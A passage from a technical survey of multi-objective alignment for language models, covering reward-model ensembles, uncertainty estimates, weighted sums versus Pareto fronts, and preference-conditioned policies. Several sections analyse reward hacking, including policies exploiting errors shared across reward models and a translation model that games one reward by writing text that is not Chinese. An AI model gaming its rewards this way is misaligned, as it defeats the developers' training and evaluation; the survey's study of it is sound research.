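Using different companies' models made little difference here. The average correlation between strong models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more, with six strong and five weak judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weak judges' lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues measured verdicts on fixed pairs and did not train policies on them. Shared errors would probably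 do more damage in training, because optimization favors responses that exploit them.

### Uncertainty estimates and conservative training

Cautious rules use the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate it: 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen model, eight adapters, randomly switching off parts of a model trained with DPO, and a statistical estimate for the final layer alone. The tests used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors.

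No method performed best in every case. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the underlying model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. The predicted probabilities were usually accurate to within 10 percentage points on average, but larger models were more often overconfident.

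These results are encouraging for ordinary responses, but *RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning. An ensemble can have well-calibrated probabilities on a benchmark even if all its members give the wrong scores to the strange responses that a policy later produces.

Developers can also add caution earlier in training, by keeping the policy close to its starting model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, with higher values keeping the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version against the mean of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured the damage by adding up how far the growth in reward exceeded the growth in accuracy.

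| β in the DPO stage | Damage in the later stage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The evidence for this striking pattern is thin. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the ranking cannot be statistically significant, although the paper claims it is. The KL penalty in the later stage also rose with β, so the versions differed in two ways. The measure is also unstable because it divides by the starting reward. In one run, the gap between reward and accuracy reached minus three million.

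The explanation proposed by Sahoo and colleagues is also doubtful. They argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit, but the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions. The proof in the appendix also reaches the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The experiment is worth repeating with more values of β and several seeds. It does not test cautious combining rules, because the later stage used a plain mean as the reward.

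### Do the other designs escape?

Adding a second objective can limit reward hacking, since a response that exploits one reward may score badly on the other, but it does not do so reliably. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes models trained with GRPO to translate English into Chinese, using two rewards. The Llama policy raised one reward, TRank, at the expense of the other, BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, and often wrote text that was not Chinese at all. GPT-based evaluation rated it well below the model before training. A large penalty for text in the wrong language stopped this, but the penalty could be added only after someone had noticed the problem.

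Limits can stop training before a reward becomes unreliable, if the developer knows where that point is. Merging specialist models preserves any exploits they have learned. Preference-conditioned training has the same weakness, because the policy learns from the same scores. To limit hacking of another reward, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues mixed 10% ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, into the reward for Conditional Language Policy.

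Conditioning a policy on reward weights can also spread one error across many trade-offs. In the tax example, helpfulness model 1 gives the padded list 10 points, and the list's harmlessness score is 7. If that model supplies the helpfulness reward, the padded list has the highest weighted total whenever helpfulness has a weight above about 0.27. The policy would then give the same bad reply across nearly three quarters of the weight range. A steerability test might show only that the policy responds weakly to its weights, and the hypervolume would rise despite the error.

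### An ensemble for each objective

Nothing prevents a developer from combining the two ideas. With M objectives and K reward models for each, the total reward is

w₁ · combine(r₁₁, …, r₁K) + … + w_M · combine(r_M1, …, r_MK)

where "combine" is the mean, the minimum or another ensemble rule. Averaging the three helpfulness models gives the padded list 4 points for helpfulness and the deductions reply 7. Deductions is also more harmless, by 8 to 7, so it now beats the padded list at every weight.

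The order of the two steps matters for any rule that penalises disagreement. The three helpfulness scores for evasion are 9, 8 and 10, which have a variance of 0.67. Pooling them with its harmlessness score of 1 raises the variance to 12.5, so the rule would penalise a real conflict between objectives as if it were an error. Combining the scores within each objective first avoids this, and still heavily penalises the padded list, whose helpfulness scores of 10, 1 and 1 have a variance of 18.

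Using five reward models for each of three objectives requires 15 scores per response, although adapters or shared networks would reduce the memory needed. Because the objective weights are applied after scoring, a policy conditioned on them could train on any number of trade-offs with the same 15 reward models and no extra scoring per response.

Rentschler and Roberts' reward already has this structure, with constant weights. It is a weighted sum of several evaluators' answers to several questions, such as whether a response is correct and whether it is concise, with one set of weights for the evaluators and another for the questions. Conditioning the policy on the question weights would be a small change, but it would not remove the errors that all the evaluators share. If all three helpfulness models gave the padded list 10 points, their average would still be 10.

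## Does a weighted sum miss good compromises?

Even if every reward model were accurate, adding up their scores might rule out compromises that people want. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the usual objection, that a weighted sum can find only the parts of the Pareto front that curve outwards. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this especially serious for language models, because their rewards depend highly non-linearly on their parameters.

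The objection applies equally to most preference-conditioned methods. Panacea, Conditional Language Policy and Directional Preference Alignment let users change the weights, but for any given weights they still train the model towards the highest weighted total. (Merging can miss a compromise for a different reason, which is that neither specialist may ever produce it.)

### A compromise that no weights select

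On a chart with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the total means moving this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an achievable outcome. If the front has a dent, the line passes the outcomes inside it before reaching the best total, whatever the weights.

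Suppose a prompt has three possible replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, helpfulness weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With any weights, the hedged answer totals 0.4 and the better of the other two answers totals at least 0.5. So no weight vector ranks the hedged answer first, although neither of the other answers beats it on both objectives.

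But training maximises a policy's average reward, and a policy can choose at random. One that gives the blunt answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats the hedged answer on both. Rejecting the hedged answer is therefore correct if only averages matter. With many similar prompts, the policy can get the same averages without randomising by answering half of them bluntly and refusing the rest. If the hedged answer scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would beat this mixture, and equal weights would select it.

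### Why the front of averages has no dents

The same argument works for any two policies, A and B. Using A with probability p and B otherwise gives

average rewards = p · (average rewards of A) + (1 − p) · (average rewards of B)

As p goes from 0 to 1, the outcome moves along the straight line between the two policies' outcomes. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a straight line through it with the whole set on one side, and at a Pareto-optimal point at least one such line is defined by weights that are not negative. No achievable outcome has a higher total under those weights, so every point on the front is a best outcome for some weight vector.

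However, it may not be the only best outcome. In the example, equal weights give the same total, 0.5, to the coin flip, to constant refusal and to every mixture in between. Lowering the helpfulness weight from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the best policy from always blunt to always refusing, so a user adjusting the weights would see a sudden jump. A weight of zero on an objective also creates ties, since the sum then ignores improvements on it.

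A KL penalty removes the ties. If two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would earn the average of their rewards with a penalty below the average of their penalties, so it would score higher than either. The table uses the exact solution with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three replies equal probability.

| Weight on helpfulness | Blunt | Refusal | Hedged | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
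|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The outcome now changes smoothly with the weights, but mostly over a narrow range. With β = 0.01, the same shift from mostly refusing to mostly blunt would happen between weights of 0.49 and 0.51. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on the front. This is a drawback of weighted sums, though more finely spaced weights can deal with it.

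### What Panacea's theorem proves

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front for almost every weight vector, under two assumptions. The model must be flexible enough to reach the highest possible total for every weight vector, and its policies must be able to represent every probability distribution over responses.

The second assumption allows mixing, which makes the set of outcomes convex, so maximizing weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front. In the last step, if training on many weight vectors at once reaches its maximum, the policy must be optimal for all but a negligible share of them, because otherwise the average total could still rise.

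The proof treats the training objective of a mixture of two policies as the average of their objectives. This is exact for rewards. With a KL penalty, the mixture does at least as well as the average, so the conclusion still holds. With DPO, the mixture can do worse than the average, so the proof needs more work to cover that case. For example, suppose two policies both give the preferred response a probability of 0.5, but one gives the rejected response 0.001 and the other gives it 0.5. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, their DPO objectives average −0.35, while a policy with the averaged probabilities gets −0.41.

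The theorem also covers the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome and can select points inside a dent. If the ideal in the example is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, the hedged answer's largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other replies. The rule therefore selects the hedged answer when applied to each reply, but when applied to average rewards it selects the coin flip, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.25.

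Zhong and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff rule, using DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. With two Llama models, the weighted sum reached hypervolumes of 0.322 and 0.337, and the Tchebycheff rule reached 0.317 and 0.334. The Tchebycheff rule should have scored higher if the weighted sum had missed much of the front. The test is weak, because the differences are small and the scores measure how accurately the policies rank existing responses, not the quality of what they write.

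### When the objection holds

Averages are the wrong measure if every reply has to be acceptable. Suppose each reply must score at least 0.3 on both objectives. The hedged answer passes, while the coin-flip policy fails every time, despite its better averages. Checking each reply separately, as CGPO does, would detect these failures.

The objection also holds when the value of a reply is not a linear function of its scores. If people value a reply at the sum of the square roots of its scores, the blunt answer and the refusal are each worth 1 and the hedged answer is worth 2 · √0.4, or about 1.26. The log-sigmoid and minimum rules address this by reshaping or comparing each reply's scores before training averages them. A developer can still add the reshaped scores, and with square roots the weighted sum selects the hedged answer for any helpfulness weight between about 0.37 and 0.63. MaxMin-RLHF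 instead takes the minimum of average rewards, so the coin flip still scores higher than the hedged answer, at 0.5 to 0.4.

A third case arises when the model cannot represent the ideal policy or training fails to find it. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot in general trace the whole Pareto front for linear models that learn several tasks. Zhong and colleagues adapted their convexity argument from the same paper. The two results are compatible because a small linear model cannot mix its solutions freely. A language model can easily randomise between two replies to one prompt, but a small adapter may not produce the right mixture on every prompt. Lee and colleagues call free mixing an idealisation for any single network. Always choosing the most probable token would also remove the randomness that mixing requires.

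Lu and colleagues point out that the relation between a model's parameters and its rewards is non-linear. This does not by itself make the Pareto front non-convex, but it can keep training from reaching a policy that the front's shape would let a weighted sum select.

### Changing the weights during training

Several methods start from the objection that weighted sums miss good compromises, and report better results than fixed weights. But if a new policy beats a fixed-weight policy on every objective, it also has a higher total under that policy's own weights, so the fixed-weight run failed to maximise its own weighted sum. For every choice of weights, a compromise that weighted sums really miss would have a lower total than some other achievable outcome.

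Lu and colleagues propose two methods. In the hypervolume-guided version, a person sets the weights. After each training step, the method tests the model and multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has not extended the front, and approaches 2 if the model has extended it a lot. But it applies to the whole weighted total, so it changes neither the relative weights nor the best policy. In GRPO's usual form, the multiplier has no effect because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

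The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for correct, concise and clear answers. Across three algorithms and three weight vectors, the hypervolume-guided version beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons. In the one of those four that used GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, but that gain was probably due to chance if their implementation used the standard GRPO formula.

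The gradient-based version needs no weights from a person. An objective's gradient, ∇Jᵢ, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. The method computes

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₖ)

then multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η and μ control the speed of change, and rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient and if improving it also helps the others. The table compares this version with fixed weights under GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. Each figure is an average over the best checkpoints of a run.

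| Weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity | GRPO: accuracy | Tokens | Clarity | REINFORCE: accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 | 75.5% | 1,361 | 0.825 |
| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |

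The gradient-based version matched or beat all three fixed weight vectors on every objective, which suggests better optimisation. With a third algorithm, RLOO, its responses were shorter and clearer but less accurate than those from one of the fixed vectors. The changes in the weights are also consistent with better optimisation. The model learned to be concise quickly, so the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was harder to learn. Under GRPO, the gradient-based version also reached its front faster, in about 63 steps on average compared with 72 for fixed weights.

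Lu and colleagues also report that their methods gained little with two other models, for which shorter answers were less accurate. The compromises that a weighted sum misses should matter most when objectives conflict like this, so the small gains are a further reason to doubt that the methods find them.

### Stopping where no objective can improve

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which looks for a "Pareto stationary" point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective. Like MOC, PAMA makes the combined update as small as possible and uses advantages instead of full gradients.

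PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then uses the smallest of the resulting values as the combined advantage. For a response with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3, it uses 0.3. For one with 0.8 and −0.2, it uses zero, so the policy learns nothing from that response. An equal-weight sum would give 0.55 for the first response and 0.3 for the second.

At a Pareto stationary point, some set of non-negative weights makes the combined gradient zero:

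c₁∇J₁ + … + cₖ∇Jₖ = 0

The same equation holds wherever a weighted sum with weights c reaches its maximum. It can also hold inside a dent, where fixed-weight training would drift towards one of the extremes. So PAMA might in principle stop at a compromise that a weighted sum misses. But the condition is only local, and a mediocre policy can also meet it. The convergence proof also represents the policy by a single probability, which is far simpler than a model choosing among many responses.

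The PAMA experiments do not test for dents. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write positive and long film reviews, a larger GPT-2 to be funny and long-winded, and Llama 2 7B to be harmless and long-winded. PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum on both objectives in the first and third experiments. In the second, both methods produced long replies, but the weighted sum hardly improved humour. A long review can easily be positive, so there may be little conflict to resolve in the first experiment. In the second, the weighted sum may have neglected humour because the length reward had the larger scale, which normalisation would address. PAMA also changes both the combining rule and the treatment of negative advantages.

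When Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for their mathematics task, it reached only 34% to 38% accuracy with answers of over 1,900 tokens, far behind every fixed weight vector. The original code was not public, so their version may differ from it. Still, a model may learn very slowly from pass-or-fail rewards if the training rule ignores any response with one below-average score.

### One group of criteria at a time

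Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train on one objective at a time instead of adding the objectives together. They use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which experts wrote lists of criteria, or rubrics. The team sorts the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They then train with GRPO on one class at a time, switching classes after each pass through the data.

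| Qwen3 model | Weighted sum | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Both methods had the same number of updates, and the results are averages over five seeds. But each result is a single score that combines the criteria, much like the total the baseline was trained on. A higher score is again a sign of better optimisation, and it cannot show a new trade-off between the classes.

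Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in reward variance. Averaging criteria that are not perfectly correlated brings the scores of different responses closer together. With 16 responses per prompt, the variance was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. The lower variance would make good and mediocre responses harder to tell apart, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation should undo much of this effect.

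The order of the classes also mattered. Lan and colleagues tried a search that trains briefly on each class, then trains fully on the one that helps most. With 30% of the data used for searching, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.712 to 0.746, and training took about 30% longer. The search could have picked some classes more often than others, but over 15 rounds it picked each class exactly three times. Each class therefore got the same total emphasis as in a fixed rotation, and the improvement came from the order of training.

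### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A direct test would be to continue training the final policy from one of these methods with fixed weights, once for each weight vector on a fine grid. Each run would have to keep the same algorithm and reward scaling and have enough steps to converge.

- If at least one weight vector leaves the policy roughly where it is, a weighted sum can support that compromise, and the original method had only optimised better.
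- If a run improves every objective, the policy had not yet reached the front.
- If every run raises its total only by giving up one objective for another, the policy is probably at a compromise that weighted sums miss.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no further training. Researchers could take two fixed-weight policies, choose between them at random for each prompt, and compare the average rewards with those of the new policy. If some mixture of the two does at least as well on every objective, the new policy offers no advantage on average. The new policy could still give better individual replies, like the hedged answer, so the comparison should also count how many replies are acceptable on every objective. None of the three papers includes either test in its main experiments.

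## Is one conditioned model as good as separate models?

A separate model for each weight vector can use all its capacity for one trade-off, so researchers often treat a set of such models as the ideal that a conditioned model should match. However, the number of models grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models and five require 1,001.

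### The cost of separate models

Lee and colleagues trained 11 fixed-weight policies with PPO, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per policy. At that rate, the 66 policies for three objectives would take about 610 GPU hours, and the 1,001 policies for five objectives would take about 9,300.

| Approach | Training runs | Stored models | Extra work when answering |
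|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | One per weight vector | One per weight vector | None |
| Merging, averaged parameters | One per objective | One per objective | Averaging the specialists for each weight vector |
| Merging, mixed predictions | One per objective | One per objective | Running every specialist for every token |
| Prompt conditioning | One | One | A few more tokens in the prompt |
| Parameter conditioning | One | One, plus extra parameters for each objective | Setting or averaging parameters for each weight vector |

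Adapters make storage a minor concern when there are few objectives. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, used adapters of 6.6 million parameters with a 9-billion-parameter model. Eleven such adapters would add less than 1% to the model's size, though 1,001 would add almost three quarters. The difference in training is bigger, since their five fixed-weight specialists needed 160,000 sampled responses, compared with 32,000 for a conditioned policy.

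How much time conditioning saves depends on the implementation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Rewards-in-Context took a fifth as long as separate PPO runs. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which used the newer Qwen3-8B, reports 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context and 143.77 hours for separate runs, about 42 times as long. Models from both methods took 0.05 seconds to generate a token, while mixing the predictions of specialist models took 0.12 seconds.

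A developer who wants to offer only three settings may not need conditioning. Training three separate policies would take about 28 GPU hours at Lee and colleagues' rate.

### Specialists win at the extremes

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tested Conditional Language Policy mainly on news summaries, with a 220-million-parameter T5 model as the policy. The three rewards measured word overlap with a reference summary, factual consistency with the article, and general quality. The factuality reward favoured short summaries, while the other two favoured longer ones. They compared the method with Rewarded Soups and with a policy that received the reward weights in its prompt and was trained on the same range of weight vectors.

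The three-reward experiments covered 13 weight vectors. When one reward had all the weight, Rewarded Soups was the specialist for that reward, and it beat the conditioned policies. At intermediate weights, the full version of Conditional Language Policy consistently beat Rewarded Soups' merged specialists. The attention-only version was competitive with the full version.

The three specialists together had as many training steps as each conditioned policy, so they won at the extremes with a third of the training each. These experiments did not include policies trained separately for intermediate weights, so they show that conditioning can beat merging at those weights, but not that it can match a dedicated model.

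With two rewards, the prompt-based policy also beat Rewarded Soups over most of the front, but its outcomes were bunched together. The full and attention-only versions of Conditional Language Policy were steerable after 10,000 steps, while the prompt-based policy took about 60,000 and still had a narrower range after 90,000. The prompt-based policy's front collapsed to a point with a 60-million-parameter T5 model but was much better spread with a 770-million-parameter model. Larger models may be better at acting on numbers in a prompt.

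One article shows the difference in steering. It is about a radio presenter called Cash, whose first name it never gives, and also mentions another presenter, Kenny Everett. With most of the weight on factuality, the full version of Conditional Language Policy described Cash only as a radio DJ. With most of the weight on word overlap, it added more detail but called him Kenny Cash (his name is Dave) and placed his first show on Radio London (he started in Canada). The prompt-based policy called him Kenny Cash at all three weight vectors tested.

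The team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries that 770-million-parameter policies wrote of 2,000 articles, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reverse. The full version's win rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than Rewarded Soups' and 11.6 points higher than prompting's. The attention-only version led them by 9.5 and 16.5 points. The version that copies only the final layer did about as well as prompting and fell 3.1 points behind Rewarded Soups. Gemini did not judge summaries at the extreme weights, where the specialists had the advantage.

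The same ranking largely held on Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 11-billion-parameter reward models.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tried to improve how a prompt-conditioned policy learns. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws a weight vector, writes it into the prompt and samples two responses from the current policy. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted total counts as preferred in the usual DPO loss.

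The loss uses only the order of the totals. In the tax example, the deductions response leads by 2.5 points at equal weights, and the evasion response leads by 1.1 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.9, but the loss counts both leads equally.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of PaLM 2 on assistant replies and on summaries of Reddit posts. MO-ODPO produced a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned policy trained with reinforcement learning. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 responses from the larger models, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'. Its lead was smallest over the other prompt-conditioned policy, which suggests much of its advantage over merging came from conditioning rather than DPO.

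The exception to this pattern was a baseline that averaged the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO. Its merged policies reached the highest score on each individual reward and covered a very wide range. But each specialist did badly on the reward it had not been trained for, so the compromises between rewards were worse than MO-ODPO's. Total training was the same, with two epochs for MO-ODPO and one for each specialist. In the T5 experiments, too, the specialists did better at the extremes and the conditioned policy did better in between.

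### How sampling can make a policy collapse

Most of these methods draw their training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls where the weight vectors fall, and α = 1 makes the sampling uniform. With two objectives and α = 0.5, 41% of the vectors put at least 90% of the weight on one objective, compared with 0.2% when α = 5.

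A prompt-conditioned policy can work poorly if α, which controls how balanced the reward weights are during training, is badly chosen. On assistant replies, Gupta and colleagues found that a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, presumably because its training included too few compromises. On summaries, a high α made the outcomes cluster around a single point. Training only on nearly equal weights gives a policy little incentive to respond to differences between them. The best values were 1.0 for assistant replies and 0.7 for summaries.

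Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal with another prompt-conditioned policy. Of the values 0.5, 1 and 5, the highest worked best for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for the pair humour and helpfulness. A developer can't know in advance which value a new pair of objectives needs. Parameter conditioning seems less fragile, since Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that Conditional Language Policy behaved broadly consistently across sampling distributions.

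### Training on the weights served worst

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts the sampling distribution during training. Each objective has its own α, which starts at 1. Before each policy update, the method draws eight weight vectors, generates a response for each and computes the weighted totals. It then changes the distribution so that weight vectors with low totals become more likely:

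gᵢ = average of (total − mean total) · (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ)

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ)

If the responses with an unusually high weight on harmlessness have below-average totals, g for harmlessness is negative, its α rises, and later batches put more weight on harmlessness. With η = 0.1, a g of −0.5 raises α by about 5%. The policy then trains with PPO on 64 responses to weight vectors drawn from the new distribution.

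For this adjustment, MAESTRO replaces each raw reward with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch, so that a reward with a large scale does not dominate. PPO still uses the raw rewards.

A weight vector can have a low total even when the policy serves it well. In the tax example, the best replies total 9 or 10 when one objective has all the weight, but the best possible total is about 7.2 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.78. Even a perfect policy would appear to serve that weight vector worst, because MAESTRO does not compare totals with the best achievable total. Using ranks does not solve this, since a compromise reply usually ranks in the middle on both objectives.

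The table compares the methods on Llama 2 7B. The hypervolumes are averages over five seeds, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
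| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO also had a much better worst case. Its weighted total at its worst weight vector was 0.76, against 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best. On summaries, MAESTRO was level with Bone Soups in hypervolume, but three of the four other methods had a better worst case.

The conditioned model's Pareto fronts matched or beat those of the 11 separate PPO policies, although training it took no longer than training one of them. This is the most direct evidence that one model can replace many. But if a policy trained for one fixed set of reward weights is beaten at those weights, it has not reached its optimum, so longer or better-tuned separate runs might have outperformed the conditioned model.

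Adaptive sampling accounts for only part of the gain. In a test with fixed distributions, the best α covered as wide a range on harmlessness and helpfulness as adaptive sampling did, but with somewhat worse trade-offs. The gap was much larger on humour and helpfulness.

The policy also learned to use weights in a way that carries over to other objectives. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on one pair of objectives and changed the prompt to name the other pair. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the model's scores before this training. A parameter-conditioned policy cannot do this, because its extra parameters are tied to particular objectives.

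### A test on current open models

Karouzos and Aletras released LambdaMix in November 2026 and tested it on open models from 2025 and 2026. The method adds one adapter per objective to a frozen model. The same weight vector mixes the adapters to generate each response and, after GDPO's normalisation, weights the rewards used to update them. Training cycles through four weight vectors: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. All four start at equal weights and spread out during training.

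The table gives hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness. The specialists are the better of two sets of five fixed-weight policies, one set trained with GRPO and the other with GDPO.

| Model | Before training | Specialists | Best merged policies | Routing | Weights in the prompt | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.784 | 0.440 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
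| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.796 | 0.855 |

Hypervolume slightly favours methods with more outcomes, and LambdaMix had 11 while each set of specialists had five. This cannot explain the whole result, because on Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, better on both than any of the ten specialists. Changing the weights changed its helpfulness score by up to 1.93, compared with 0.30 for the prompt-based policy.

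On Olmo 3 7B, a routing method called HoE performed best. It trains a specialist for each of the two objectives, merges the specialists into a third policy, and then trains a router to choose among the three according to the user's weights. HoE used 96,000 training responses, three times as many as LambdaMix. Olmo had by far the lowest score before training, so it may have benefited most from the extra data.

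In a second task, the models had to solve school mathematics problems while obeying two rules, such as using at most 40 words or answering as a JSON object. LambdaMix again led on all three Qwen models, scoring 0.810 on Qwen3.5-9B against 0.695 for the strongest baseline. HoE again led on Olmo, by 0.558 to 0.529. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving the weight from the rules to correctness raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% and lowered compliance from 97.8% to 74.5%, with accuracy rising and compliance falling at every step.

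The third task was to rewrite online comments so that they reveal less about their authors while keeping most of the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 0.386, behind the GRPO specialists (0.426) and HoE (0.429). Without GDPO's normalisation it scored 0.438, but its lead over HoE was then about one verdict on a test set of 111 comments. Normalisation helped on all four models in the first task, two of four in the second and neither of the two in the third, so a developer would have to test LambdaMix with and without it.

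### The price of sharing one model

A control policy gives a fairer comparison with separate training. Karouzos and Aletras trained the same two adapters on Qwen3.5-9B, with the same data and budget, but kept the weights equal throughout. Changing the adapter mixture afterwards hardly affected this policy's scores, yet its hypervolume was 0.820, well above the specialists' 0.741. About 60% of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists therefore comes from something other than conditioning. Each specialist had only one adapter, and the second adapter or its starting values may have made training more effective.

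The published figures also imply that the control's scores add up to more than LambdaMix's at equal weights. The hypervolume calculation rescales each score s to (s + 9)/18. A rectangle with an area of 0.820 has sides that add up to at least 2 · √0.820, or 1.81. The control's outcomes differ so little that its two rescaled scores add up to at least about 1.795 at any mixture, so its original scores add up to at least 14.3. LambdaMix's original scores add up to 14.1 at equal weights.

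The policy trained only for equal weights did slightly better at those weights than the conditioned policy, by at least 0.25 points over the two scores together. This gap is small compared with the range of nearly two points on each score that conditioning provides, and without repeated runs it could be due to chance. It is still a better estimate of how much conditioning lowers the scores than the comparison with single-adapter specialists, which makes conditioning appear to raise them.

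### Limits of the benchmarks

Conditioning saves the most resources when there are many objectives, but most tests use two or three, though Panacea's experiments use up to ten. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), a study of steerable alignment, lists among its limitations that it steers two objectives at a time, takes every score from a reward model and uses one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset. The other studies have much the same limitations.

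Luo and colleagues tested only training-free methods, with two to ten preferences, and scores generally fell as the number of preferences grew. Listing four preferences in the prompt raised the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that satisfied all four from 43% to 70%, as judged by GPT-4o. Prompting is a strong baseline for a current model, but most papers on conditioned training leave it out.

Luo and colleagues compared trained and untrained methods on helpfulness and humour. The trained methods (separate PPO runs, Rewards-in-Context and mixed specialists) all responded smoothly to the preference weights. But they generally scored lower than the untrained model with the weights written in its prompt, and they sometimes exploited flaws in the reward models. The prompted model did not follow the weights reliably. Luo and colleagues' own method runs the untrained model once for each preference and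 mixes the predictions. It scored high and followed the weights better, but took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a single model.

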